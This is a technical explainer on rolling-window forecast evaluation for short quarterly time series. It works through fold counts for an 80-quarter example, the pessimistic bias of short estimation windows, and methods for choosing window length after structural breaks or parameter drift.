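# Rolling-window evaluation of forecasts on short time series: window length, number of folds and bias

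## How a rolling-window forecast evaluation is set up

Rolling-window evaluation tests how well a model forecasts a time series, a series of measurements at regular intervals such as quarterly sales or inflation. The analyst picks a past date, fits the model to a stretch of data that ends there, forecasts a later value and compares the forecast with what happened. The analyst then moves the date forward and repeats the process. The average error over these attempts estimates how far off the model's real forecasts will be. This is routine with thousands of observations, but twenty years of quarterly figures make only 80. Each quarter used for fitting is one fewer for testing, so the choice of setup matters a good deal.

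### Why the fit to past data misleads

Fitting a model once to all the data and measuring how closely it follows them tends to understate its forecast errors, because the coefficients were chosen to make the measured errors small. Suppose a linear regression has the right form, with k coefficients, n observations and noise of variance σ². Its expected average squared error is σ²(1 − k/n) on the data used to fit it and σ²(1 + k/n) on fresh outcomes at the same predictor values. With eight coefficients and 40 observations, these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ², so the fit understates the squared error by a third. With 400 observations, they are 0.98σ² and 1.02σ², a difference that rarely matters. Adding a predictor of pure noise raises k, which improves the fit and worsens the forecasts.

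Relations between economic variables also change, and a single fit to the whole history can hide these changes. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, examined up to 43 quarterly variables from each of seven rich economies over 1959–99. They ran Granger causality tests, which check whether a predictor's past values help to explain the target beyond what the target's own past explains. Over the full sample, the tests were significant for 40 percent of the relations with inflation and 44 percent of those with output growth. They then simulated forecasts two quarters ahead for 1971–84 and for 1985–99. Only 9 percent of the inflation predictors and 12 percent of the output predictors beat an autoregression (a model that forecasts a series from its own past values) in both periods. Predictors with significant test results were no more likely to beat it in both periods.

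For example, the gap between long and short interest rates in the United States passes the full-sample test for GDP growth at the 1 percent level. In forecasts four quarters ahead, its mean squared error was 0.48 times that of the autoregression in the earlier period and 2.51 times in the later one. The simulated forecasts showed a failure that the full-sample test did not detect. But good results in simulated forecasts don't guarantee later accuracy either, since a predictor that did well in 1971–84 was no more likely than one drawn at random to do well afterwards.

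In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) accepts tests on simulated forecasts as a way to compare forecasts, but argues that full-sample methods are simpler and more compelling for comparing models.

### The procedure

Economists call the exercise "pseudo-out-of-sample" forecasting: out of sample because the model has not used the outcome, pseudo because the analyst could have. In Stock and Watson's illustration, a researcher who wants a forecast for the first quarter of 1990 estimates the model on data through the last quarter of 1989, just as she would if it really were 1989, and then moves on a quarter. In general terms:

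1. Choose three numbers. The estimation window, R, is the stretch of observations that goes into one fit, and also their number. The horizon, h, is how many periods ahead the target lies. The step, s, is the distance from one forecast origin to the next, where the forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use.
2. Place the first origin at observation R and fit the model to observations 1 to R. The date of this origin is the split date. Choices that depend on the data, such as the number of lags, belong to this step too and may use nothing later than the origin.
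3. Forecast the value at R + h.
4. Take the outcome minus the forecast, and convert this error into a loss.
5. Move the origin forward by s and repeat, for as long as the data contain an outcome h periods ahead.
6. Average the losses.

A fold consists of one forecast origin, its estimation window and the outcome forecast from that origin. The forecast errors from all the folds form the evaluation sample, and P is the number of these errors.

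Forecasts more than one period ahead (step 3) can be direct or iterated, a distinction Stock and Watson draw in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*. A direct forecast comes from a regression of the value h periods ahead on what was known at the time. An iterated forecast comes from running a one-period model forward h times. The direct regression loses at least h observations from each window. In a window of 40 quarters with a horizon of four, the last usable pair joins quarter 36 to quarter 40, so the regression has at most 36 pairs, and fewer if it includes lags.

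The loss in step 4 is usually one of these, with e for the error:

- Squared error is e². Its average is the mean squared error (MSE), and the square root of that (RMSE) is in the units of the series.
- Absolute error is |e|, and its average is the mean absolute error (MAE).
- Scaled absolute error is |e| divided by the mean absolute error, within the estimation window, of a naive forecast that repeats the last value (or, for seasonal data, the value a year earlier). Its average is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

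Squared error favours forecasts of the mean and absolute error favours forecasts of the median, so the choice between them matters when outcomes are skewed. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe researchers who scored every method by absolute error but trained only their own method to minimise it, which made the comparison unfair. The denominator of MASE is normally the error of a one-period naive forecast, so a MASE above 1 at a horizon of four quarters does not mean that the model did worse than a naive forecast over those four quarters. On a single series with one fixed denominator, MASE ranks models just as MAE does. If the analyst recomputes the denominator at every origin, folds whose estimation windows have small changes between periods get more weight.

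### Which data to keep, and when to refit

After the first fold, the analyst has to decide whether to keep the oldest data. A rolling window has a fixed length, so it drops the oldest observations as the origin advances. An expanding window always starts at the first observation and grows, so R describes only the first fit, and the average loss mixes models estimated on different amounts of data. The general trade-off is between more data and more recent data. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the expanding window a good choice for short series, and mention a hybrid that expands at first and rolls later.

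The forecaster also has to decide whether to re-estimate the coefficients at each origin. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, called this recalibration, as opposed to updating, which keeps the old coefficients and only adds the new observations as inputs. How much recalibration matters depends on the model. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared retraining schedules on large collections of daily and weekly series. For global models, which learn one set of parameters from many series, point forecasts lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy even with no retraining. Exponential smoothing, fitted separately to each series, got steadily worse as refits became rarer. A model for one short series also has to be fitted separately, and refitting it takes little computing time, so there is seldom a reason to skip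 it.

Rolling-window evaluation takes more work than holding out the end of the series once. The M-Competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, held out the end of each series once, using the last 8 observations for quarterly series, according to Forecast Pro's *out of sample testing*. The effects of an unusual period can partly average out across many series. But one series with one forecast origin gives only one error at each horizon, and that error may be due more to a recession or a good Christmas than to the model.

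### Eighty quarters laid out

Let T be the total number of observations. Then

number of folds = floor((T − R − h)/s) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The last possible origin is T − h, because a later one would have no outcome to check against, and the formula counts the steps of length s that fit between R and there. An example in Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, agrees with it: 25 observations, forecasts three periods ahead and a first origin at observation 15 make 8 origins.

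For example, a series of 80 quarters might run from the first quarter of 2006 to the last of 2025. Real series of this length are common enough; the Adelaide holiday trips in *Cross Validation of Time Series Models* have 80 observations. With R = 40 and h = 4, the first fold fits the model to quarters 1–40, which end in 2015, and forecasts quarter 44, the last of 2016. With s = 1, the next fold uses quarters 2–41 and forecasts quarter 45. The last of the 37 folds uses quarters 37–76 and forecasts quarter 80. An expanding window would have the same origins and targets, but its last fit would use quarters 1–76.

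With s = 4, the origins fall at quarters 40, 44, 48 and so on up to 76, which makes 10 folds. The saving in computation is negligible here, and every target is a fourth quarter. This matters if the series is seasonal, because the evaluation contains no four-quarter-ahead forecasts for the other three quarters. A step of 3 gives 13 folds, with targets in all four quarters. A step of 5 also covers all four, but it gives only 8 folds and leaves quarter 80 untested because the last origin falls at quarter 75.

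Changing R moves the split date:

| R | First target | Folds, s = 1 | Folds, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | last quarter of 2012 | 53 | 14 |
| 40 | last quarter of 2016 | 37 | 10 |
| 60 | last quarter of 2021 | 17 | 5 |

With R = 60, each fit has 50% more data, but the tests cover little more than four years. The quarters of 2020, when the pandemic disrupted many economic series, are all used for fitting but never as targets. R = 24 gives 53 folds over thirteen years, but the model in each is much weaker. A one-period regression with four lags and four seasonal terms would estimate eight coefficients from 20 usable rows. Neighbouring folds also share most of their data, so the 53 folds do not provide 53 independent pieces of evidence.

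For small samples, Svetunkov suggests letting the horizon shrink at the end of the series, which yields a few more forecast errors. In the example with R = 40 and s = 1, origins 77 to 79 cannot support a four-quarter forecast but can support shorter ones. This gives 40 errors at one quarter ahead, 39 at two, 38 at three and still 37 at four. Reporting these separately is better than pooling them, because a model that is good at one quarter ahead may be poor at four.

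### Words with several meanings

The terminology developed in several fields at once and is inconsistent. "Window" usually means the estimation window, but *Expanding window approach*, a guide to the R package tscv, also uses it for the block of outcomes under test. In their inflation study, Stock and Watson compute a "rolling RMSE" over a 15-quarter window of forecast errors, which is unrelated to model fitting.

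The term "fixed" is more confusing because it is used for two different schemes. *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995) sets out three schemes: recursive (the expanding window), rolling, and fixed, in which the coefficients are estimated only once. *Fixed window approach* (Häußer, 2026), another guide to tscv, uses "fixed window" to mean a window of fixed length that moves, which econometricians call the rolling scheme.

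"Cross-validation" most often means k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and predicts each part from all the others, both earlier and later. In a post on R-bloggers (2011), Rob Hyndman preferred the name "time series cross-validation" for rolling-origin evaluation, which he saw as the natural counterpart of leaving out one observation at a time. That name is now common, so cross-validated forecast errors in a paper may come from either method. In work on data streams, rolling-origin evaluation is called "prequential evaluation".

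The meaning of P varies between papers. West and McCracken use it for the number of predictions, which is 37 in the example. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, use it for the number of observations after the first window, which is 40. They write the number of predictions as P − τ + 1, where τ is the horizon h, so the number of folds is still 37.

### Where the practice came from and how people set it now

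Hewamalage and colleagues trace an early description of the rolling origin to Armstrong and Grohman in 1972. For a long time there was no systematic account of the design choices, until Tashman supplied one in his 2000 review. He complained that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to run the test, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare. For individual series, he recommended rolling origins, recalibrated coefficients and more than one test period. He also found that few forecasting programs ran such tests adequately.

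Software can run these evaluations, but its defaults may not match the intended design. According to R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*, the function tsCV in R's forecast package forecasts one period ahead and uses no rolling window unless the user sets a length for one. To get the 37 folds above, the user has to set both the window and the horizon. In the tscv package, the user enters the number of origins to skip, which is one less than the step s. Its guide skips 17 to get non-overlapping 18-month tests, so s = 4 corresponds to a skip of 3. The number of training sets can also differ from the number of folds. The example in R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation using fable* starts with 12 quarters of Australian beer production and adds one at a time, which gives 207 training sets from 218 quarters. The last set contains the whole series and has no outcome left to test,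 so there are 206 folds at a horizon of one.

Published designs differ mainly in how much data is available. Stock and Watson used a window of ten years, or 40 quarters, for American inflation. Their data ran from 1953 to early 2008, a total of 221 quarters, which allows 178 forecasts at a horizon of four quarters. Zanotti chose expanding windows partly because his weekly sales series, which he considered short, had at least 157 weeks for training and 52 for testing. With a horizon of 13 weeks and a step of one, this gives 40 origins per series, about as many as in the 80-quarter example, but he could average over some 15,000 series.

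There is no settled rule for where to put the split date, and Clark and McCracken found little guidance on it in the literature. In the applied work they surveyed, the ratio of test observations to observations in the first window ran from 0.05 to 10, and equal splits were fairly common. In the 80-quarter example, R = 40 gives an equal split, while R = 60 and R = 24 give ratios of about 0.3 and 2.3, both well within that range.

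## What the average error estimates and which way it is biased

An equal split of 80 quarters scores models fitted to 40 quarters, but the model that makes the real forecasts will normally be fitted to all 80. The scored models are therefore weaker, and their average error tends to be too high as an estimate of that model's error. How much this bias matters depends on what the analyst uses the average for.

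### Four uses of one number

Analysts take the average loss from a rolling-window evaluation as the answer to at least four questions:

- How large is the expected loss of this method when it has R observations to learn from?
- How large is the loss of the deployed model, with the particular coefficients that all T observations gave it?
- How large will the loss be in the period ahead, such as the four quarters of 2026?
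- Which of two methods forecasts better?

The average directly estimates L(R), where L(n) is the expected loss of a model fitted to n observations. The function L is called the learning curve. If the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same at every date, then a window of 40 quarters and the outcome that follows it have the same joint distribution at every origin. Every fold then has an expected loss of L(40), so the expected value of the average is also L(40). The overlap between neighbouring windows affects the average's variance but not its expected value.

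L(40) is the right target for a forecaster who will also use only the latest 40 quarters for the real forecast, consistent with Giacomini and White's view that a forecasting method includes its window. A forecaster who will fit the model to all 80 quarters needs L(80) instead.

Even L(80) is an average over all the samples of 80 quarters that could have occurred, while the deployed model's coefficients come from one. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) distinguishes this average from the loss of the deployed model, and regards the latter as the relevant quantity in most applications. The score contains very little information about the deployed model's loss. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for linear regression with independent normal errors. Given the predictor values, the least-squares coefficients are independent of the residuals.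 The true loss of the fitted model depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, so a good score doesn't indicate that this sample happened to give good coefficients.

Their argument carries over to rolling windows if the predictors are outside variables. The proof requires only that adding a multiple of a predictor to the outcomes leaves the score unchanged. Rolling windows meet this condition because the coefficients in every window shift by the same amount, leaving the forecast errors unchanged. The proof does not strictly cover models that use past outcomes as predictors. In any case, the fitted model's loss varies fairly little from sample to sample. For a regression with eight predictors, 80 observations and noise variance 0.9, it has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around a mean of 1.00.

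The loss in the next period is far less predictable than the expected loss. If forecast errors are normal with mean zero and an expected square of 1, a single squared error is below 0.46 half of the time and above 3.84 one time in twenty. More folds improve the estimate of the expected loss but don't make the next period's loss less variable.

Bates and colleagues cite earlier work according to which comparing two models is, in some sense, easier than estimating the error of either. Both models face the same shocks, so part of the noise cancels when their average errors are compared. But the difference between L(40) and L(80) does not cancel, because it is larger for some models than for others.

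### How a short window changes the ranking

Least squares allows an exact calculation. Suppose the outcome is a linear function, with no intercept, of k independent standard normal predictors, plus noise of variance v. The analyst fits this model to R independent observations and forecasts a new one.

1. The forecast error is the new noise plus the errors in the coefficients, each multiplied by a new predictor value. Since the predictors are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error is v plus the expected sum of the squared coefficient errors.
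2. Let X be the matrix of predictor values in the window. Given X, the coefficient errors have covariance matrix v(X′X)⁻¹, so their expected squares add up to v times the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of (X′X)⁻¹.
3. Averaged over all possible windows of Gaussian predictors, (X′X)⁻¹ equals the identity matrix divided by R − k − 1. This is a standard property of the inverse Wishart distribution, and *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) uses it in the same short proof. The trace is then k/(R − k − 1).

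The expected squared error is therefore

L(R) = v(1 + k/(R − k − 1)).

With eight predictors and 40 observations, the factor in brackets is 1.26, compared with 1.2 in the earlier calculation, which kept the predictor values fixed. New predictor values add to the error because some fall where the window contained little data.

In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) credit this result to Breiman and Freedman (1983) and state it for models that omit relevant predictors. The variance due to the omitted predictors becomes part of v. Adding a useful predictor therefore lowers v but raises k, and whether the lower v outweighs the higher k depends on R.

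For example, suppose that a model with two predictors has v = 1.0, and that six further predictors would reduce v to 0.9. The formula gives these expected squared errors:

| Observations used for fitting | 8 predictors, v = 0.9 | 2 predictors, v = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.380 | 1.095 |
| 40 | 1.132 | 1.054 |
| 60 | 1.041 | 1.035 |
| 80 | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| unlimited | 0.900 | 1.000 |

At R = 40 the small model has the lower loss, 1.05 against 1.13 for the large model. With all 80 quarters the large model has the lower loss, 1.00 against 1.03. The two losses are equal at 63 observations, so every shorter rolling window favours the small model, which will forecast worse in deployment. The window of 40 overstates the large model's loss by 0.13 and the small model's by only 0.03. The ranking also reverses for direct forecasts four quarters ahead, which lose four observations from each fit.

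Quarterly economic predictors are neither independent of each other nor independent over time, so the exact figures do not apply to them. But a model with more coefficients still usually gains more from extra data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, found this pattern in 90 real series, each cut to 1,000 observations. They compared one-period forecasts from five statistical methods, such as exponential smoothing, and five machine-learning methods, such as random forests. The methods were trained on an expanding window that started at 18 observations.

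Averaged over the series, the statistical methods ranked better in short samples and were still ahead at 144 observations, but the machine-learning methods overtook them in longer samples. When the task was to forecast the next 18 observations, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical methods. On this evidence, a flexible method that loses at R = 40 will often still lose at 80. The ranking reverses only if the curves cross between R and T, which is more likely for models of fairly similar complexity.

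Economists also often want to know which model is right, which is a different question from either ranking. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, separate tests of accuracy at the true coefficients from tests of accuracy at the estimated ones. When the smaller model is a special case of the larger, the first kind checks whether the extra coefficients are zero, and the second checks whether they are far enough from zero, and estimated accurately enough, to improve forecasts in a sample of the given size. In the example, the six extra predictors do matter, so the larger model is right, but it should forecast worse than the smaller one in windows of 40.

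*Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) examines the gap between R and T for models whose number of predictors grows in proportion to the sample. The standard test of equal accuracy is valid for expected future accuracy only if P²/T goes to zero as the sample grows, where P is the number of test observations. Otherwise the test measures the accuracy of the coefficients from the training sample alone. This limit gives no cut-off for a given series, but in a series of 80 observations, testing on 40 gives a ratio of 20 and testing on nine gives a ratio of about 1. In the paper's simulations, tests with large P also had little power, which may favour simple benchmarks too much.

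If the simple model has the lower average error at R = 40, the extra predictors may be useless, or the window may be too short to estimate their coefficients. A lower error for the complex model is stronger evidence that it is better, because the short window puts it at a disadvantage that will shrink when it is fitted to all the data. This assumes that the analyst did not pick the complex model as the best of many on the same folds, which would make its score too optimistic.

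### The limit on designs that train only on the past

A longer window reduces the bias but leaves fewer quarters to test. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved that no arrangement of folds avoids this as long as training always precedes testing. Let α be the smallest share of the sample that any fold uses for training, and β the share of the sample that the folds together test. Then

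α + β ≤ 1.

The proof takes two lines:

- Let p be the earliest observation that any fold tests. All tested observations lie between p and T, so there are at most T − p + 1 of them.
- The fold that tests p trains only on earlier observations, of which there are p − 1. The two counts add up to at most T, and dividing by T gives the inequality.

With R = 40 and a horizon of one quarter, both shares are 0.5 and the design reaches the limit. With R = 24, the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. At a horizon of four quarters, the shares sum to slightly less than 1 because the three quarters between the first window and the first target count toward neither share.

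The result requires no assumption about the data or the model. The only way to avoid it is to train on data from after the test point, as k-fold cross-validation does. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that k-fold scores are typically too high as well, because each fit leaves out part of the data. But with ten folds of an 80-quarter series, each fit uses 72 quarters, and the eight-predictor model's expected loss at that length is 1.01. Training on later data risks leakage, which can make scores too low. In a simulation by Li on pure noise, scores from shuffled folds indicated forecasting skill that did not exist.

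An expanding window has the same α and β as a rolling window with the same split date, but it trains on more data on average. In the example, its fits use 40 to 79 quarters, increasing by one each time, with a mean of 59.5, while every rolling fit uses 40. If the test data consist of m blocks of equal length, the mean training share is 1 − β(m + 1)/(2m). Li proved that no design that trains only on the past can exceed this share, which approaches 1 − β/2 as m grows. If the folds tested the entire sample, the average fit would use less than half of it.

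The expanding window cuts the eight-predictor model's bias from 0.13 to 0.05, but the two-predictor model still wrongly ranks first. Averaging the formula over fits of 40 to 79 observations gives expected scores of 1.05 for the eight-predictor model and 1.04 for the two-predictor model.

Li combines the bias and the noise in one lower bound. Suppose that the series is stationary, that the test blocks have equal length and do not overlap, and that the learning curve falls at a decreasing rate. Then the expected squared distance between the average score and L(T) is at least

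[L((1 − β/2)T) − L(T)]² + cS/(βT).

Here S is the long-run variance of the losses, meaning their variance adjusted for correlation between periods, and c is a positive constant. The squared term comes from the bias. Because the curve flattens out, the average loss across training sizes is at least the loss at the average size, and the average size is at most (1 − β/2)T. The last term comes from the noise. Testing more of the sample lowers the noise and raises the bias, so no value of β makes both vanish.

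For the eight-predictor model with β = 0.5, the squared bias is (1.04 − 1.00)², or about 0.002. A squared normal error with mean 1 has variance 2, so with independent losses and c = 1 the noise term is 2/40 = 0.05. Even the rolling window's squared bias, 0.017, is only about a third of that. On one short series, the noise in a model's score is therefore usually a bigger problem than the bias.

The short window also shifts the expected difference in loss between the two models by 0.10 in favor of the small model. For a single series, this shift is smaller than the standard error of the average difference, which would be about 0.17 if errors were normal and independent across the 40 folds. But in a study of many series, averaging reduces the noise and not the shift. A benchmark that scores methods on hundreds of series with short windows can therefore produce a precise ranking that is wrong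 for anyone who has longer series.

### When more data does not help, or the future is different

Li's bias result assumes that L(n) never rises with n, but for some methods it does, even on stationary data. One example is least squares when there are more predictors than observations and it picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly. The formula of Belkin and colleagues also covers this case. With 40 predictors that together contribute a variance of 1, and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error is 2.55 with 20 observations, 4.58 with 30, infinite with 39 to 41, and 2.03 with 80.

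Ten indicators with four lags each already give forty predictors, so 40 quarters can be an especially bad window length for testing such a model. According to work that Belkin and colleagues cite, penalising large coefficients by the right amount removes the peak. Li points out that the bias is still bounded when the curve is not monotone, because the expected score lies between the lowest and highest values of L for training sizes from αT to T. The expected score may then be above or below L(T).

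Stationarity is the more doubtful assumption for twenty years of economic data. Without it, the expected loss depends on the date as well as on n, so a single learning curve no longer describes the method. If the relations between variables were different in the older quarters, a deployed model fitted to all 80 quarters may be worse than one fitted to the latest 40. L(40) may then be lower than the deployed model's loss, and a rolling score would be too optimistic.

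The score can also be too low if the future is harder to forecast than any period in the test. Suppose that the noise variance in the eight-predictor example rises from 0.9 to 1.3 just after the sample ends. The coefficient estimates are as good as before, so the deployed model's expected loss is 1.3 plus 0.10 from estimation error, or 1.40. The rolling evaluation at R = 40 gives 1.13. A rise in the noise variance to 1.03, about 15 percent, is enough to cancel the bias from the short window, and a larger rise makes the score too low. Economic volatility can change by much more than this.

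A model's fitted coefficients can also fail when the series moves outside the range of the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues show a steadily rising series on which machine-learning models, fitted to the raw values, could hardly forecast anything above that range. A rolling evaluation over a stable stretch would not reveal the problem, because each target would fall inside the range of its training window. Modelling changes instead of levels fixes the problem in that example, but an analyst has to know about it first.

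Li gives a simple argument that averaging the folds more carefully can't solve this. If two processes produce identical losses in all the tested periods, but their expected losses differ by Δ in the rest of the sample, their average losses over the whole sample differ by (1 − β)Δ, where β is the share of the sample tested. An estimate based on the tested losses is the same for both processes, so for one of them it must be wrong by at least half that difference. If the target is a future period, none of which the folds have tested, the error for one of them is at least Δ/2. This could happen, for example, if the future period includes a kind of recession that the test sample lacks.

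On real series the pessimistic bias seems to be more common. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) scored each method on the first 70 percent of each of 62 series, then refitted it to all of that 70 percent and measured its loss on the remaining 30 percent. This is close to a direct test of whether a score predicts the loss of the deployed model. Evaluations that kept the time order tended to overstate the later loss, while variants of k-fold cross-validation tended to understate it. However, these were half-hourly, hourly and daily series, mostly with a few thousand observations, so the results don't show how often a change in the economy would outweigh the learning-curve bias on 80 quarters.

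### Estimating the loss at full length

One remedy is to start forecasting as early as possible and give the early, imprecise forecasts less weight. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, do this for one-period forecasts from an expanding window. They weight each squared error by the reciprocal of 1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where x contains the predictor values for the forecast and X those in the window, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. An error therefore gets less weight when the window is short or the new predictor values are unusual. In their simulations with small samples, the weighted average picked the correct model considerably more often than the unweighted average.

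The weights rest on the assumption that the model is correctly specified, and Brooks and colleagues do not prove that the weights are optimal. Picking the correct model is also a different aim from picking the one that will forecast best with 80 observations, as the comparison of the two nested models showed.

Li recommends reporting each fold's loss against its training size, instead of a single average, so that the reader can extend the curve towards L(T). With an expanding window the curve is hard to interpret, because the folds with the most training data are also the latest. If the loss falls as the training size grows, the extra data may have improved the model, or the economy may have become calmer. The American interest-rate gap, which was a good predictor of GDP growth before 1985 and a poor one afterwards, would produce a curve that rises for reasons unrelated to training size.

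Forecasting the same targets from windows of different lengths avoids the confusion of size with date. For example, the analyst can forecast each of quarters 61 to 80 one quarter ahead, first from the 40 quarters before it and then from the 60 quarters before it. Both averages now contain the same shocks. In the regression example the part of the loss due to estimation is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the step from 1/60 to 1/80 is half as large as the step from 1/40 to 1/60. This gives

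estimate of L(80) = 1.5 × loss at 60 − 0.5 × loss at 40.

With the expected losses from the table, the calculation gives 1.00 for the eight-predictor model and 1.03 for the two-predictor model, very close to the true values. It ranks the models correctly even though the two-predictor model has the lower expected loss at both window lengths tested.

Real averages over 20 targets vary widely around their expected values. At a window of 60, the average difference in loss between the two models would have a standard error of about 0.2, even with independent normal errors, while the difference to detect at 80 is 0.025. Extrapolation increases the noise because it multiplies one noisy average by 1.5 and subtracts half of another. Windows of 24 or 30 quarters would add points to the curve, but those points come from the same 20 outcomes and lie further from 80.

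The shape of the curve is therefore more useful than the extrapolated number. If one model's loss is still falling steeply at 60 quarters while another's has levelled off, their ranking at 40 is a poor guide to their ranking at 80. If the loss rises as the window gets longer, the oldest quarters may be making the forecasts worse, and perhaps the deployed model should not use all 80.

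## How long the estimation window should be

Whether the deployed model should use all 80 quarters depends on how closely the older ones resemble the present. A short window gives noisy estimates because it contains few observations, while a long one may give outdated estimates because it includes quarters when the series behaved differently. Window length can also determine which of two models appears to forecast better, so an analyst who tries several windows and reports the best result needs a stricter test.

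### A shift in the mean

A simple case shows how the two problems trade off. Suppose the observations in a series vary independently around their mean with variance v, and the mean rose by d exactly b quarters ago. The forecast for the next quarter is the average of the last m observations, where m is at least b.

1. The average contains b observations from after the shift and m − b from before it, so its expected value is too low by d(m − b)/m.
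2. The average of m independent observations has variance v/m.
3. The expected squared forecast error is v, from the next quarter's own noise, plus the variance of the average and the square of its bias.

No forecast can avoid the first v. The excess loss is therefore

v/m + d²((m − b)/m)².

With v = 1 and a shift 20 quarters ago, the excess losses are:

| Window m | No shift | d = 0.3 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
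| 20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.144 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.275 |
| 80 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.575 |

After the small shift, a window of 30 quarters does better than one of 20, even though a third of its data predates the shift. The ten older quarters reduce the variance by 0.017 and add only 0.010 of squared bias. After the large shift, the squared bias they add far exceeds the reduction in variance.

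Setting the derivative with respect to 1/m to zero gives the best share of pre-shift observations, v/(2d²b). For d = 0.3 the share is 28 percent, which means a window of about 28 quarters. For shifts smaller than about 0.18, the optimum would require more pre-shift observations than the series contains, so the best window is all 80 quarters.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the same trade-off applies to regression coefficients. For one normally distributed predictor with mean zero, their result gives an excess loss of

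v/(m − 2) + d²a(a + 2)/(m(m + 2)),

where a = m − b is the number of observations from before the break, and d² is now the squared change in the coefficient times the variance of the predictor. Without a break, this is the learning curve from the previous section with k = 1. They also show that old data are more useful if the noise variance rose at the break, because the old observations are then the more precise ones. The derivation assumes that the predictors are independent of the noise at all dates, which rules out past values of the series itself.

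The best window also changes with the time since the shift. With d = 0.3, it includes all the data for the first five quarters after the shift, because there are too few new observations to give a usable average on their own. After ten quarters the best window is 22 or 23 quarters, and after twenty it is 28. The window that did best over past folds may therefore not be the best for the next forecast.

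### Choosing a window after a sudden break

In practice the analyst knows neither the date nor the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann propose five methods:

- Post-break window: estimate the date of the last break and fit the model only to later data.
- Trade-off: also estimate the size of the break and the noise variance on each side of it, and choose the window that minimises the resulting formula for the expected loss.
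- Cross-validation, here meaning a test on the end of the series: forecast the last part of the data from every possible starting date, and keep the starting date with the lowest mean squared error.
- Weighted average: combine the forecasts from all the starting dates, with more weight on those that had lower errors in the same test.
- Pooling: give the forecasts from all the starting dates equal weight.

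Of the five methods, only the first two need an estimated break date. Such estimates are poor in samples of about this size. In simulations with 100 observations and a large break after observation 75, the estimated date averaged observation 62. When the break was small and came after observation 25, the estimate averaged observation 16, and the trade-off method used 87 observations although only 75 came after the break.

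Even knowing the correct break date may not help much in a series of 80 quarters. If the break came 20 quarters ago, the post-break window has 20 observations. By the earlier formula, estimating eight coefficients from 20 observations adds 0.73v to the expected loss, compared with 0.11v from 80. Using only the post-break data therefore lowers the expected loss only if the older data would add a bias of more than roughly 0.6v.

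Cross-validation avoids estimating the date of the shift but relies on few forecast errors. Pesaran and Timmermann required a window of at least 10 percent of the sample and tested on the last 25 percent. With 80 quarters, 52 starting dates are compared on the same 20 forecast errors. In the example with d = 0.3, the expected losses from windows of 30 and 80 differ by only 0.02. Even if the analyst could observe 20 independent targets, each 20 quarters after such a shift, the average difference in loss would have a standard error of at least 0.08, so cross-validation would often choose the wrong window.

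No method did best throughout their simulations, which used 100 to 200 observations. Without a break, the full sample was best, and cross-validation and pooling did two or three percent worse if they did not use an estimated break date. After a small change in the effect of a predictor, the two averaging methods did best, again without an estimated date. After a large change, it was better to estimate the date first. If only the noise variance changed, the full sample generally did best. With 80 quarters of data, it is therefore worth looking for a large break, especially if the analyst knows of a cause, such as a new tax or a change in how the statistics are compiled. A small break will be hard to find, and acting on a wrong date can hurt the forecast more than ignoring the break.

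### Choosing a window when the parameters drift

The relations in a series may also change gradually. Suppose that the mean rises by a total of D over T quarters, in equal steps. The average of the last m observations is then about m/2 quarters out of date, which gives it a bias of about Dm/(2T). The excess loss is roughly

v/m + D²m²/(4T²),

and it is smallest when m = (2vT²/D²)^(1/3). With v = 1 and T = 80, the best window is about 23 quarters if the mean moves by one standard deviation of the noise over the twenty years, and about 37 if it moves by half of that. If the total drift stays the same, a series twice as long needs a window only 1.6 times as long.

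Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3) for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly, including regressions on past values of the series. The growth rate does not give the length for a particular series, so they estimate it as follows:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject constancy, use the whole sample.
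2. Otherwise, estimate the current coefficients by a regression that lets each coefficient follow a straight line over time. The window for this pilot regression comes from Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation.
3. For each candidate window, fit the ordinary regression and make a forecast. Choose the window whose forecast is closest to the one from the pilot regression.

The search covers windows between 1.5 and 4 times T^(2/3), with a floor of 20 observations. For T = 80 the range is 28 to 74 quarters, so it excludes little except very short windows. The pilot regression estimates a level and a slope for each coefficient, so a model with eight coefficients becomes one with sixteen, which is a lot to estimate from part of an 80-quarter series. The method also picks one window for the whole model, although some coefficients may drift faster than others.

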